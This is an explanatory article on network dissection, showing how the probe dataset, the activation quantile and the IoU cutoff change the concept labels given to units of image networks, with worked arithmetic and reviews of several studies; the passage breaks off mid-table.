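# How the choice of probe dataset and activation threshold changes the concept label of a neural network unit

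## How network dissection gives a unit its label

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the scene it shows, through a long series of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the numbers in those calculations, so nobody has written down what each one is for. To find out, researchers often examine the network's small components, called units, one by one. They run a labelled collection of images or texts through the network and name each unit after the concept that best matches its strongest responses, such as "horse", "lamp" or "stairway". The name depends on the collection and on how strong a response must be for researchers to count it, as well as on the network. Network dissection, published in 2017 by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the classic procedure for producing such names automatically.

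### Units and activation maps

Network dissection labels the units of a network. A convolutional image network has layers of learned filters. Each filter slides across the image, or across the output of the previous layer, and computes a number called an activation at every position. The activation is high where the local pattern fits the filter well. The output of one filter is called a channel, and each channel counts as one unit. A unit's activations form a grid called an activation map, which shows coarsely where in the photograph the unit responds. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, and each produces a 13 by 13 map for a photograph of 227 by 227 pixels.

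In layers without sliding filters, a unit is a single neuron. A language model produces one activation per neuron for every piece of text it processes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) extends the term to any function that returns a single number for an input, including weighted combinations of neurons. Only the narrower sense, one neuron or one convolutional channel, matters for network dissection.

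### Why anyone wants the names

A unit can respond to a concept that the network was never trained to label. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. The scene classes included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but no training label identified airplanes. Unit 150 of the last convolutional layer still responded to them. On ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs, a threshold on this unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

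Labels also make it possible to describe how a network reaches an answer. In the same study, the researchers switched units off by forcing their output to zero. The four units whose removal most damaged the class "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Without those four of the 512 units, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. The removals show that these units matter to the class, regardless of their labels. The labels add an explanation that a person can judge, which is that the network recognises ski resorts by snow, mountains, houses and trees, but this explanation is only as accurate as the labels.

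In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units are the right things to name. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a random rotation, which loses no information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. So, at least by the group's own measure, not every direction through the layer has a nameable response.

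Before 2017, people named units by hand. In one study, they looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and wrote a short phrase for it. This is feasible for a few hundred units, but ResNet-152, a later network, has about two thousand in its last convolutional layer alone.

### Broden, the probe dataset

To automate the naming, Bau and colleagues needed images in which someone had already marked where each concept appears. They merged five annotated image collections (ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset) into one called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". In network dissection, Broden supplies both the probe dataset, which is the set of images that researchers run through a trained network to label its units, and the concept vocabulary, which is the list of concepts from which a label may come.

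| Category | Average images per concept | Number of concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | A program |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

A colour occurs, on average, in about 1,500 times as many images as a scene does, so base rates (how often each concept occurs in the probe dataset) differ greatly between categories. Annotators outlined most objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program assigned every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

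To merge the collections, the group joined synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", blocked 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car") and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the method, gives Broden's total as 1,197 concepts, but the category counts in the table add up to 1,376. The totals probably differ because some words belong to more than one category and the lower figure includes them only once, since the code that Bau and colleagues released assigns each label a single primary category. The vocabulary also has gaps. For example, Zhou and colleagues mention that a unit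 might respond to "the corner of a room", which Broden has no word for.

### From activations to a label

Network dissection first runs every Broden image through the network once, without any training. For each image $x$ and unit $k$, the program stores the activation map $A_k(x)$.

The next step is to decide which activations count as "on". Units work on different scales, and an activation of 20 may be routine for one and extreme for another, so one cutoff for all of them would make little sense. Bau and colleagues fixed a share instead. This is the activation quantile, τ, and they set it to 0.005. For each unit they then looked up the activation threshold $T_k$, the value that the unit exceeds at exactly that share of positions, counting every position of every map in the dataset:

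$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is the unit's activation at a position. Every unit is therefore on at exactly 1 in 200 positions, however strong or weak its activations are. On maps of 13 by 13 positions, that is fewer than one position per image on average. A unit that responds to horses will have nearly all of its "on" positions in the few images that contain horses.

An activation map has a much lower resolution than the annotations, so the program enlarges it to match them by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring grid points with weighted averages. The mask $M_k(x)$ consists of the pixels where the enlarged map, $S_k(x)$, is at least the threshold $T_k$. Every pixel in the mask then counts equally, whether its activation is just above the threshold or at the peak.

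Now the program compares the mask with the annotated region $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that mask and concept share divided by the area that either of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars mean "number of pixels in". Both sums run over many images before the division, so each pair of unit and concept gets one score for the whole dataset rather than an average of per-image scores.

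For each concept, the sums include only the Broden images with at least one label from that concept's category. A photograph from the textures collection, for example, has texture and colour labels, but nobody outlined the objects in it. If it showed a horse and the unit responded to the horse, the formula would count those pixels as an error without this restriction. The score for "horse" therefore uses only images with object labels, and the score for "striped" only images with texture labels. The restriction seems sensible, but it means that the scores of two candidate concepts for the same unit may be based on different sets of images.

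Finally, the program selects the concept with the highest IoU for the unit. If that IoU exceeds the cutoff of 0.04, the program reports the unit as a detector of that concept. Otherwise, the unit gets no label. A unit that exceeds the cutoff for several concepts is labeled only with the highest-scoring one. To compare whole layers or networks, the researchers counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

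### A worked example

In an invented example, a probe dataset has 100,000 pixels, and every image is fully annotated. If τ is 0.005 and enlarging the activation maps causes no distortion, the unit's mask covers 500 pixels. Horses cover 1,000 pixels, 300 of which are also in the mask. The union is 500 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,200 = 0.25.

Suppose that legs cover 200 pixels and that 120 of these lie in the mask. The IoU for "leg" is then 120/(500 + 200 − 120) = 120/580, or about 0.21. Both "horse" and "leg" clear the cutoff, but the results list the unit only as a horse detector, even though the IoU for "leg" was close to that for "horse".

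A score of 0.25 is high for a real unit. Among the examples that Bau and colleagues chose for their project page, two train detectors in ResNet-152 reach 0.293 and 0.255, and two in VGG-16 reach 0.126 and 0.058. The mask in the example is also only half the size of the horse region, so even if all 500 of its pixels lay on horses, the IoU could not exceed 500/1,000 = 0.5. An overlap of 58 pixels would be enough to pass 0.04. The unit could then be labeled "horse" with nearly nine tenths of its mask on other things, provided that no other concept scored higher. That overlap is still far more than chance, since horses cover 1% of the pixels and a randomly placed mask of the same size would include about five horse pixels.

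Dividing by the union penalises both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. In the example, 60% of the mask lies on horses and the mask covers 30% of the horse area. Either share would be a simpler score, but each misses one of these errors. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with a toy case of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is on for only the dogs and the cat, so its right label is "pet". If the score is the share of "on" pictures that show the concept, "animal" does as well as "pet", because everything the unit responds to is an animal. If it is the share of the concept's pictures that switch the unit on, "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat".

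### Do people agree with the labels?

Zhou and colleagues checked their labels on an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. They did not know whether a person or the program had written the phrase. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units counted as interpretable because raters had accepted a human-written description of them. For those units, raters approved 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Raters approved 75% of object labels in the last layer but only 39% of texture labels.

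Some of the mismatches are hard to call errors because both labels fit many of the same patches. For example, the program labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and it labeled another "chequered" where the raters called it "windows".

This is decent support for the labels in the deeper layers, but the raters saw only each unit's strongest responses. Their approval does not show whether the unit also missed most instances of the concept, or what it responded to at moderate activations. It amounts to the first of the two one-sided scores in the toy case, which does not distinguish "pet" from "animal".

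### The choices inside the procedure

Network dissection runs without human judgement, but its designers had to make several choices beforehand, and these have varied between versions. By 2020 Bau and colleagues had doubled the quantile and replaced Broden's annotations with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code from the same laboratory, enlarges the maps differently and comes with a warning that this makes its results slightly different from the original's.

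Five choices remain that any user of the method has to make:

| Choice | Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Bau and colleagues, 2020, on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Broden | Held-out validation images |
| Concept vocabulary | 1,197 concepts from existing annotations | 1,825 concepts from a segmentation model |
| Activation quantile (τ) | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Matching score | IoU | IoU |
| IoU cutoff | 0.04 | 0.04 |

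## What happens to labels when the activation threshold is changed

The activation quantile τ is the easiest of network dissection's user-chosen settings to vary, because a new value requires no new images or annotations. Zhou and colleagues labelled the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, using values of τ from 0.0025 to 0.04 (the original setting was 0.005). The network, the images and the concept vocabulary stayed the same, so any difference between the labels comes from τ.

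A small τ admits only a unit's strongest responses, and raising it admits moderate ones too. When τ was below 0.005, fewer objects appeared among the labels because the small masks missed some of them. When τ was above 0.005, more units received labels for general things, such as colours, textures and large regions.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked two units across the whole range of τ, plotting for each unit the IoU of every Broden concept that was the best match at some value. Unit 46 responded most strongly to paintings, and unit 185 to horses. At strict settings, their best matches were "painting" and "horse". At loose settings, the best match for both units was the colour brown, so anyone who had dissected the network only at a loose setting would have thought the two units detected the same thing.

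The researchers chose the strict threshold of 0.005 to see which specific concepts a unit picks out. This makes sense if the aim is to tell units apart, but it doesn't make the label "brown" wrong. By the researchers' own account, both units are sensitive to brown in general, and to paintings or horses in particular.

Labels shift from objects towards colours as τ grows, partly for arithmetic reasons that would apply to any network. Another reason may be that a unit's moderate responses fall on different things from its strongest ones.

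### How the size of the mask limits the score

IoU depends on how large the mask and the concept are, as well as on where they lie. Let $m$ be the share of all pixels that the mask covers, and $p$ the share that the concept covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m,p)}{\max(m,p)}$$

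A unit reaches this ceiling when one of the two regions lies entirely inside the other. It can reach an IoU of 1 only if the two regions also have the same size.

At the original setting, $m$ is about 0.005 for every unit. To exceed the IoU cutoff of 0.04, a concept must then cover more than 0.02% of the pixels (0.04 × 0.005) and less than 12.5% (0.005/0.04). A concept outside this range cannot become a unit's label, however closely the unit's activations match it.

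Colours lie near the upper end of the range. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or about 9.1%. Its ceiling rises from about 0.055 (0.005/0.091) at the original setting to about 0.44 (0.04/0.091) at τ = 0.04.

The same calculation works for other categories, with some guesswork. Broden has 584 object concepts, so if no pixel has more than one object label, the average object covers at most 1/584 of the pixels, or 0.17%. Broden also has 47 textures. If each texture photograph has one texture label, the average texture applies to about 2.1% of those photographs.

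| τ | Concept sizes that can exceed 0.04 | Ceiling for an average object | Ceiling for an average texture | Ceiling for an average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.01% to 6.25% | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.028 |
| 0.005 | 0.02% to 12.5% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.04% to 25% | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.08% to 50% | 0.086 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 0.16% to 100% | 0.043 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

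This pattern looks much like the results of the sweep. As τ grows, the highest possible score falls for objects and rises for colours, while for textures it peaks at an intermediate τ. A colour of average size cannot be a label at the strictest setting, and an object of average size can barely be one at the loosest.

Zhou and colleagues found fewer objects below τ = 0.005, which seems inconsistent with the ceiling for an average object being highest there. But many of the objects that units detect, such as grass, roads and mountains, probably cover far more pixels than the average object. For any concept larger than the mask, halving the mask halves the ceiling. A concept that covers 1% of the pixels has a ceiling of 0.5 at the original setting of τ = 0.005 and 0.25 at τ = 0.0025.

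A list of labelled units on MIT CSAIL's network dissection website gives a rough check on the colours. It shows the best concept for each of the 256 units in a layer, including units below the cutoff. Nine units have a colour as their best concept, and only one of these passes the cutoff, a red detector with an IoU of 0.08. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, red must cover less than about 7% of them for the score to be that high, so red must be rarer than the average colour. No unit has brown as its best concept.

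These figures treat $m$ as equal to τ, which is only roughly true. The program sets the threshold on the small activation map but applies it to the enlarged map, which changes the covered share somewhat. The difference can be larger because the sums for a concept include only images with labels from its category. Colours occur in every image, so $m$ stays close to τ for them, but it may not for textures. If texture photographs make up a tenth of the dataset and contain half of a unit's "on" pixels, then at τ = 0.005 the mask covers 2.5% of the pixels in those photographs, five times the share in the table. Both $m$ and $p$ should therefore be calculated over only the images included in the score.

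### A ceiling is not a score

The ceiling rules out some labels but doesn't determine which of the remaining labels a unit gets. Most actual scores are far below the ceiling. In the list from MIT CSAIL, the highest IoU is 0.19, for a car detector, and most of the units that pass score below 0.1.

The size of the mask also affects how much overlap a concept needs to pass. At τ = 0.005, a unit must have at least 74% of its mask on a colour of average size to exceed the 0.04 cutoff. At τ = 0.04, 13% is enough. A randomly placed mask would have about 9% of its area on the colour, so at the loosest setting a unit can pass with only a very weak preference for that colour.

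It still has to be some preference. On average, a random mask shares $mp$ of the pixels with the concept, which gives an IoU of roughly

$$\frac{mp}{m+p-mp}$$

This is never more than $m$. So if the mask covers at most 4% of the pixels, random placement alone should not lift any concept above 0.04. The whole sweep lies within this limit, apart from the small distortions already mentioned, so a colour label that passes there indicates that the unit has at least a slight preference for that colour.

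The guarantee no longer holds above 4%, and a random mask that covers about 7% of the pixels already passes an IoU of 0.04 for an average colour. With no threshold at all, every position counts as "on" and the IoU equals $p$. Every unit then gets the same label, the concept that covers the largest share of its images, so the label contains no information about the unit.

### How a horse unit becomes a brown unit

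The invented dataset shows how size and preference combine. It has 100,000 pixels, and horses cover 1,000 of them. At τ = 0.005, the mask covers 500 pixels, 300 of them on horses, so "horse" has an IoU of 0.25.

Suppose that brown covers 10,000 pixels and 350 of the mask's 500 pixels are brown, many of them on the horses. The union is 500 + 10,000 − 350 = 10,150, so the IoU for "brown" is 350/10,150, or 0.034. This is below the cutoff even though 70% of the mask is brown.

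At τ = 0.04, the mask grows to 4,000 pixels. Suppose 600 of these pixels lie on horses and 3,000 are brown. The IoU is now 600/(4,000 + 1,000 − 600) = 600/4,400, or 0.136, for "horse" and 3,000/(4,000 + 10,000 − 3,000) = 3,000/11,000, or 0.273, for "brown", so the label changes from "horse" to "brown".

| | Mask of 500 pixels | Mask of 4,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU for "horse" | 0.25 | 0.136 |
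| IoU for "brown" | 0.034 | 0.273 |
| Horse pixels in the mask, relative to random placement | 60 times | 15 times |
| Brown pixels in the mask, relative to random placement | 7 times | 7.5 times |

The last two rows compare each overlap with the overlap expected from a randomly placed mask of the same size. For example, the unit's mask covers 300 horse pixels, while a random one would cover about five. By this measure, the unit's selectivity for brown hardly changes between the two settings, but the IoU for "brown" becomes eight times as high. Nearly all of that increase comes from the size of the mask, since the IoU would still have risen to 0.25 if the brown share of the mask had stayed at exactly 70%.

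Horse pixels appear in the larger mask at 15 times the random level, down from 60 times in the smaller one. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the dataset has only 1,000 horse pixels and a mask of 4,000 pixels must include other things. Relative to how common each concept is in the dataset, horse is still the most over-represented concept in the larger mask, ahead of brown.

Even a perfect horse detector, a unit that responds more strongly to every horse pixel than to any other pixel in the dataset, could lose its label if the threshold is too low. If its mask has 4,000 pixels and includes all 1,000 horse pixels, the IoU for "horse" is 1,000/4,000 = 0.25. If 3,000 of the dataset's 10,000 brown pixels are also in the mask, the IoU for "brown" is 3,000/11,000 = 0.273, and the unit is labeled "brown".

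*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes Harth's variant of IoU, which corrects for chance by subtracting the overlap expected from a random mask before dividing by the union. In the example, the correction at the loose setting would lower "horse" to (600 − 40)/4,400, or 0.127, and "brown" to (3,000 − 400)/11,000, or 0.236, so "brown" would still score higher. The unit does respond preferentially to brown, and with these overlaps a region of 10,000 pixels fits a mask of 4,000 better than a region of 1,000 does.

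### Do strong and weak responses fall on different things?

When the threshold falls, more pixels enter the mask, and in the example we had to assume what they show. La Rosa and colleagues examined this in real networks, using a more flexible kind of label.

A compositional explanation, a format that Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, is a label that combines concepts in a short logical formula, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Every formula describes a region of the image. OR joins the regions of two concepts, AND keeps only the pixels they share, and AND NOT removes the second concept's region from the first's. The program computes the IoU between the formula's region and the unit's mask as before. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program starts with the best single concepts, adds one more concept to each, keeps the best few results and repeats. La Rosa and colleagues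 stopped at three concepts.

Joining concepts with OR makes a region larger, so a search for the best formula can build a label that matches the size of the mask, for example by joining several colours when the mask is large. Three colours of average size together cover about 27% of the pixels.

La Rosa and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen units using the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations. Zhou and colleagues had stopped at 4%. The result was similar, with colours making up more of the labels and objects fewer as the range widened.

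La Rosa and colleagues concluded that concept size does not explain this change in the mix of categories. They argue that lowering the threshold also increases the overlap with small concepts, and that the IoU of small concepts approaches 1 faster than that of large ones. If size were the cause, the mix should therefore stay about the same on average.

That argument fails because IoU does not approach 1 as the mask grows. Once the mask is larger than the concept, the union grows along with the mask. In the invented dataset, the IoU for "horse" cannot exceed 0.25 with a mask of 4,000 pixels, and it falls to 0.01 when the mask covers everything. The quantity that approaches 1 is the share of horse pixels inside the mask.

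They also point out that colours and objects have similar average areas but move in opposite directions. This would be a good objection if the areas were totals over the whole dataset. IoU sums over many images, so it depends on a concept's total area, which is its average area in the images that contain it multiplied by the number of those images. In Broden, an average colour occurs in about 120 times as many images as an average object. If the reported areas are averages over the images that contain the concept, colours and objects can have similar reported areas and still differ about a hundredfold in total area.

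La Rosa and colleagues' remaining argument is much better. They also labelled the units from the bottom up, using the lowest 0.5% of activations above zero, then the lowest 1%, and so on. Each bottom band contains the same share of activations as the matching band at the top, but the categories of their labels differed. The ceiling cannot explain a difference between two masks of equal size, because it depends only on the sizes of the mask and the concept, so strong and weak responses must fall on different parts of the images.

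La Rosa and colleagues say that units recognise different concepts at different activation levels, which is a stronger claim than saying that their labels change. A unit might respond to horses when its activation is high and to nothing in particular when it is low. The program would still return a label in both cases, because some formula always has the highest IoU.

La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values, and searched for the best formula for each range. For the weakest range, the formulas were mostly combinations of colours, or of colours and very general concepts like sky, and the same few formulas recurred from unit to unit. When they repeated the procedure on untrained networks, formulas of this kind appeared in all five ranges. They call these formulas default labels, because the search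 returns them when activations are random, and they call a range with such a label unspecialised.

The results below are for the last layer of ResNet-18, a network trained on scenes.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default label | Predictions that changed when this range was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
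| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The average IoU is highest at the thresholds where the labels are least meaningful. This is expected, because a random mask over half of the pixels has an IoU of about 0.21 with a region made of three average colours, which is more than five times the cutoff used in network dissection. IoU scores from different thresholds are therefore not comparable, and a higher best IoU at a lower threshold does not necessarily mean that a unit has a better label.

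A range of activations seems to be unspecialised because it is close to zero. ResNet-18's layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations are those nearest zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 without a ReLU, where activations can be negative and the values near zero fall in the middle range. There, 95% of the units had a default label in the middle range and only 5% in each of the two outermost ranges. Strongly negative activations can apparently correspond to specific concepts too, but network dissection never labels these activations because it uses only the highest ones.

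Default labels cannot explain everything, because ranges 3 and 4 in ResNet-18, which cover moderate activations, almost never have them. Unit 455 responded to streets in several ranges, and the settings became more specific as the activation rose. Unit 368 had labels as unrelated as windmill, closet and amusement park in different ranges. These examples support the view that at least some units respond to different concepts at different activation strengths.

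It is hard to say how many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic when they considered all five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the highest activations. But five formulas per unit give many more chances for a mismatch than one, and La Rosa and colleagues call their judgement subjective and their numbers an indication.

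Moderate activations can also cover a different concept because the activation map is coarse. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that weaker activations often surround the object that the strongest ones pick out. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, neighbouring grid points of the activation map are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, and the enlarged map falls gradually from a high value to a low one between them. A lower threshold therefore extends the mask from the horse into the grass around it, even if grass on its own would not activate the unit.

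The two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply in the looser part of the sweep. The ceiling nearly rules out colours at the original setting but allows them at τ = 0.04. What the unit responds to at moderate strength then determines whether brown or some other large concept becomes the label. For the very wide ranges in the analysis of 100 units, size and default labels probably account for much of the shift towards colours, though neither study measured how much. A cleaner test would label many bands of equal size, from the strongest activations downwards, and compare each with bands from an untrained network.

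The strict setting, which keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, leaves out others that the network also uses. In the last column of the table, masking a range of moderate activations changed about as many predictions as masking the strongest range, range 5. The top 0.5% still has a large effect for such a small set, since masking it alone changed 12.9% of predictions, almost as many as masking all of range 5, which includes it.

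### What the IoU cutoff changes

The IoU cutoff affects which units get a label, but unlike τ, it cannot change which concept scores highest for a unit.

Bau and colleagues stated in 2017 that their qualitative results were insensitive to this cutoff: a different value changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but not the order of the networks. Zhou and colleagues repeated the claim. They ranked the networks by number of distinct concepts detected, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Neither group gives the counts at other cutoffs alongside the claim.

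In the list on the project's website for the layer of 256 units, MIT CSAIL reports 99 detectors of 61 concepts at a score cutoff of 0.04. The list gives scores to two decimals, so the detectors at a few other cutoffs can also be counted.

| IoU cutoff | Units with a label | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 109 | 67 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 61 |
| 0.045 | 85 | 57 |
| 0.055 | 60 | 44 |
| 0.065 | 40 | 33 |

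Of the 99 labels, 39 have a printed IoU of 0.04 or 0.05. Raising the cutoff to 0.055 would remove all 39, leaving the network with no detectors for "person", "chair" or "pool table". Lowering it to 0.035 would add ten labels, including "lamp", "motorbike" and "waterfall".

The order of networks can stay the same when the cutoff changes, because some of the gaps between them are wide. An AlexNet trained to predict the ambient sound of video frames has 48 detectors of 21 concepts in MIT CSAIL's list. Even if the cutoff rose to 0.065 for the first network and stayed at 0.04 for the sound-trained one, the first would still have more concepts, 33 to 21.

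The ranking of two networks is less secure when they detect similar numbers of concepts. In the lists, a network trained to predict the camera's own motion has 37 detectors of 13 concepts, and one trained with a related method called learning by moving has 60 detectors of 16 concepts. That difference of three concepts could easily shrink or reverse at another cutoff. The ranking also depends on whether we count detectors or concepts, since the learning-by-moving network has more detectors than the sound-trained one but covers fewer concepts.

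When a single unit's score is close to the cutoff, a small change in the score can decide whether the unit counts as a detector. MIT CSAIL also published a second list, with 102 detectors, which appears to come from another point in the first network's training. In both lists, the best concept is "floor" for unit 176 and "waterfall" for unit 159, and all four scores appear as 0.04. But unit 176 counts as a floor detector only in the first list, and unit 159 counts as a waterfall detector only in the second, because the unrounded scores fall on different sides of the cutoff.

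## The same units labelled with two image collections

Zhou and colleagues varied the quantile τ but kept the photographs the same. The activation threshold $T_k$ also depends on the photographs, because it is computed from the unit's activations on the probe dataset. With different photographs, the same unit gets a different threshold and mask, and possibly a different label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how often the label changes by running network dissection on one network with two different image collections.

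The network was a ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on the Places365 collection to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 photographs, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. ADE20k shows whole scenes, such as kitchens and streets. The organisers of the Pascal Visual Object Classes challenge, an object recognition competition, collected the Pascal photographs to show twenty classes of object, including horses, buses and TVs.

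Ramaswamy and colleagues used the NetDissect Lite code, with the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04, on the network's last convolutional layer. These are some of the results:

| Unit | Label on ADE20k | Label on Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | car | 0.218 | 0.156 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
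| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

The labels of the first three units agree, apart from the wording. For each of the other four, the two labels have nothing obvious in common. Anyone who used only ADE20k would conclude that units 239 and 446 detect the same thing. In the full list, seven units have the label "pool table" on ADE20k, but their labels on Pascal are airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. Conversely, eleven units have the label "bus" on Pascal, but on ADE20k two of them are "autobus", two are "car", and the other seven are bookcase, cradle, field, shelf, tent, washer and bridge.

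### How many labels changed

In the study's main text, 60 of 123 units (49%) received very different labels from the two collections, but in its appendix the number is 69 (56%). Readers can check only the appendix's figure, because the appendix lists the 69 units one by one.

Both numbers depend on what counts as a different label. Of the 54 units the appendix treats as unchanged, only 24 have the same word on both collections. Another 16 have near-synonyms, such as "plane" and "airplane". The other 14 have labels that are only related, such as "crosswalk" and "road", "person" and "hair", or "runway" and "airplane". Yet the appendix counts "car" and "bus" as different, and "sea" and "boat" as well. If only identical words counted as agreement, 99 of the 123 labels would have changed.

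Both counts also leave out any unit that had a label on only one collection. They cover only the 123 of the layer's 512 units that passed the IoU cutoff on both. Some of the other 389 presumably passed on just one, but the study doesn't report how many. Counting these units as changed could only raise the share that changed.

Labels with higher scores were more likely to agree. In the full list, 27 units have an IoU of at least 0.07 on both collections, and 11 of these (41%) changed labels, according to the appendix. Eleven units reach 0.08 on both, and three of these changed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the disagreement comes from labels that barely passed the threshold. Unit 446, one of the three that changed, is labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, with one of the highest scores in the list, but "TV" on Pascal.

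### What happens when the preferred concept is missing

Because τ fixes the share of "on" positions, a unit that responds to horses will be on somewhere even in a collection with no horses. Without the high activations that horses produce, the threshold $T_k$ is lower, and the mask covers whatever the unit responds to next most strongly.

In an invented example, two collections have 100,000 pixels each, and the unit's mask covers 500 pixels in both. The first collection has 400 horse pixels, and 300 of them lie in the mask. The union is 500 + 400 − 300 = 600 pixels, so the IoU for "horse" is 300/600 = 0.5.

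The second collection has no horses but has 800 pixels of pool table, 250 of which lie in the mask. The IoU for "pool table" is 250/(500 + 800 − 250) = 250/1,050, or 0.24. If no other concept scores higher, the unit gets the label "horse" with the first collection and "pool table" with the second.

Suppose the unit's activation is around 30 on horses and around 8 on the green cloth of a pool table. $T_k$ could then be 20 for the first collection and 6 for the second. A threshold of 20 would have excluded the pool tables from the mask, but the label and its IoU don't show this. The score of 0.24 looks excellent, and only two of the 246 scores in the study's list are higher.

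Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that network dissection is limited by its dataset, because a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will not score well. A low score is harmless, since the unit then gets no label. In the invented example, however, the unit gets a respectable score for a different concept, and nobody could tell from the result that a concept was missing.

Unit 305 seems to be a real case of a label changing with the image collection. On ADE20k, its best label is "waterfall", with an IoU of 0.057, closely followed by "mountain" at 0.049. On Pascal, "waterfall" scores 0.0 and "mountain" scores 0.047. The label changes to "mountain" because the score for "waterfall" falls to zero, while the score for "mountain" stays almost the same.

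Most of the changes are harder to interpret, partly because the study's tables list labels and scores but no thresholds. If $T_k$ for unit 239 were much lower on ADE20k than on Pascal, "pool table" would look like a substitute for "horse". Another test would be to apply the Pascal threshold to the ADE20k photographs. A unit whose activation almost never exceeded that threshold would have no strong response to anything in ADE20k. The original network dissection avoids part of this problem because it merges both collections into Broden and sets one threshold for the whole dataset.

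### Three differences between the collections

ADE20k and Pascal differ in at least three ways that could change a unit's label. Their photographs show things differently, the same things appear in different amounts, and the datasets sometimes use different names for them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared photographs of the same kinds of scene in Pascal and ADE20k. A Pascal photograph labelled "bedroom" tends to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k photographs show whole bedrooms. Photographs of tree farms contain people in Pascal but not in ADE20k. A unit that responds to large, close-up animals could therefore be very active on Pascal's bedroom photographs and inactive on ADE20k's.

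The two datasets also differ in how often the same concept appears. Dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. If these are shares of photographs, about 1,200 photographs in Pascal contain a dog, compared with about 100 in ADE20k, even though ADE20k is nearly twice as large. The rates for some other concepts are much closer. Chairs, for example, have a base rate of 13.5% in Pascal and 16.7% in ADE20k.

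A difference in base rate can change a label even if both collections contain both concepts. Suppose the second collection in the invented example had 40 horse pixels, all of them in the mask. The mask covers 500 pixels, so the IoU for "horse" would be 40/500 = 0.08. If 250 of the other pixels in the mask were on pool tables, the label would be "pool table", with an IoU of 0.24.

| Horse pixels in the collection, all inside the mask | IoU for "horse" | IoU for "pool table" | Label |
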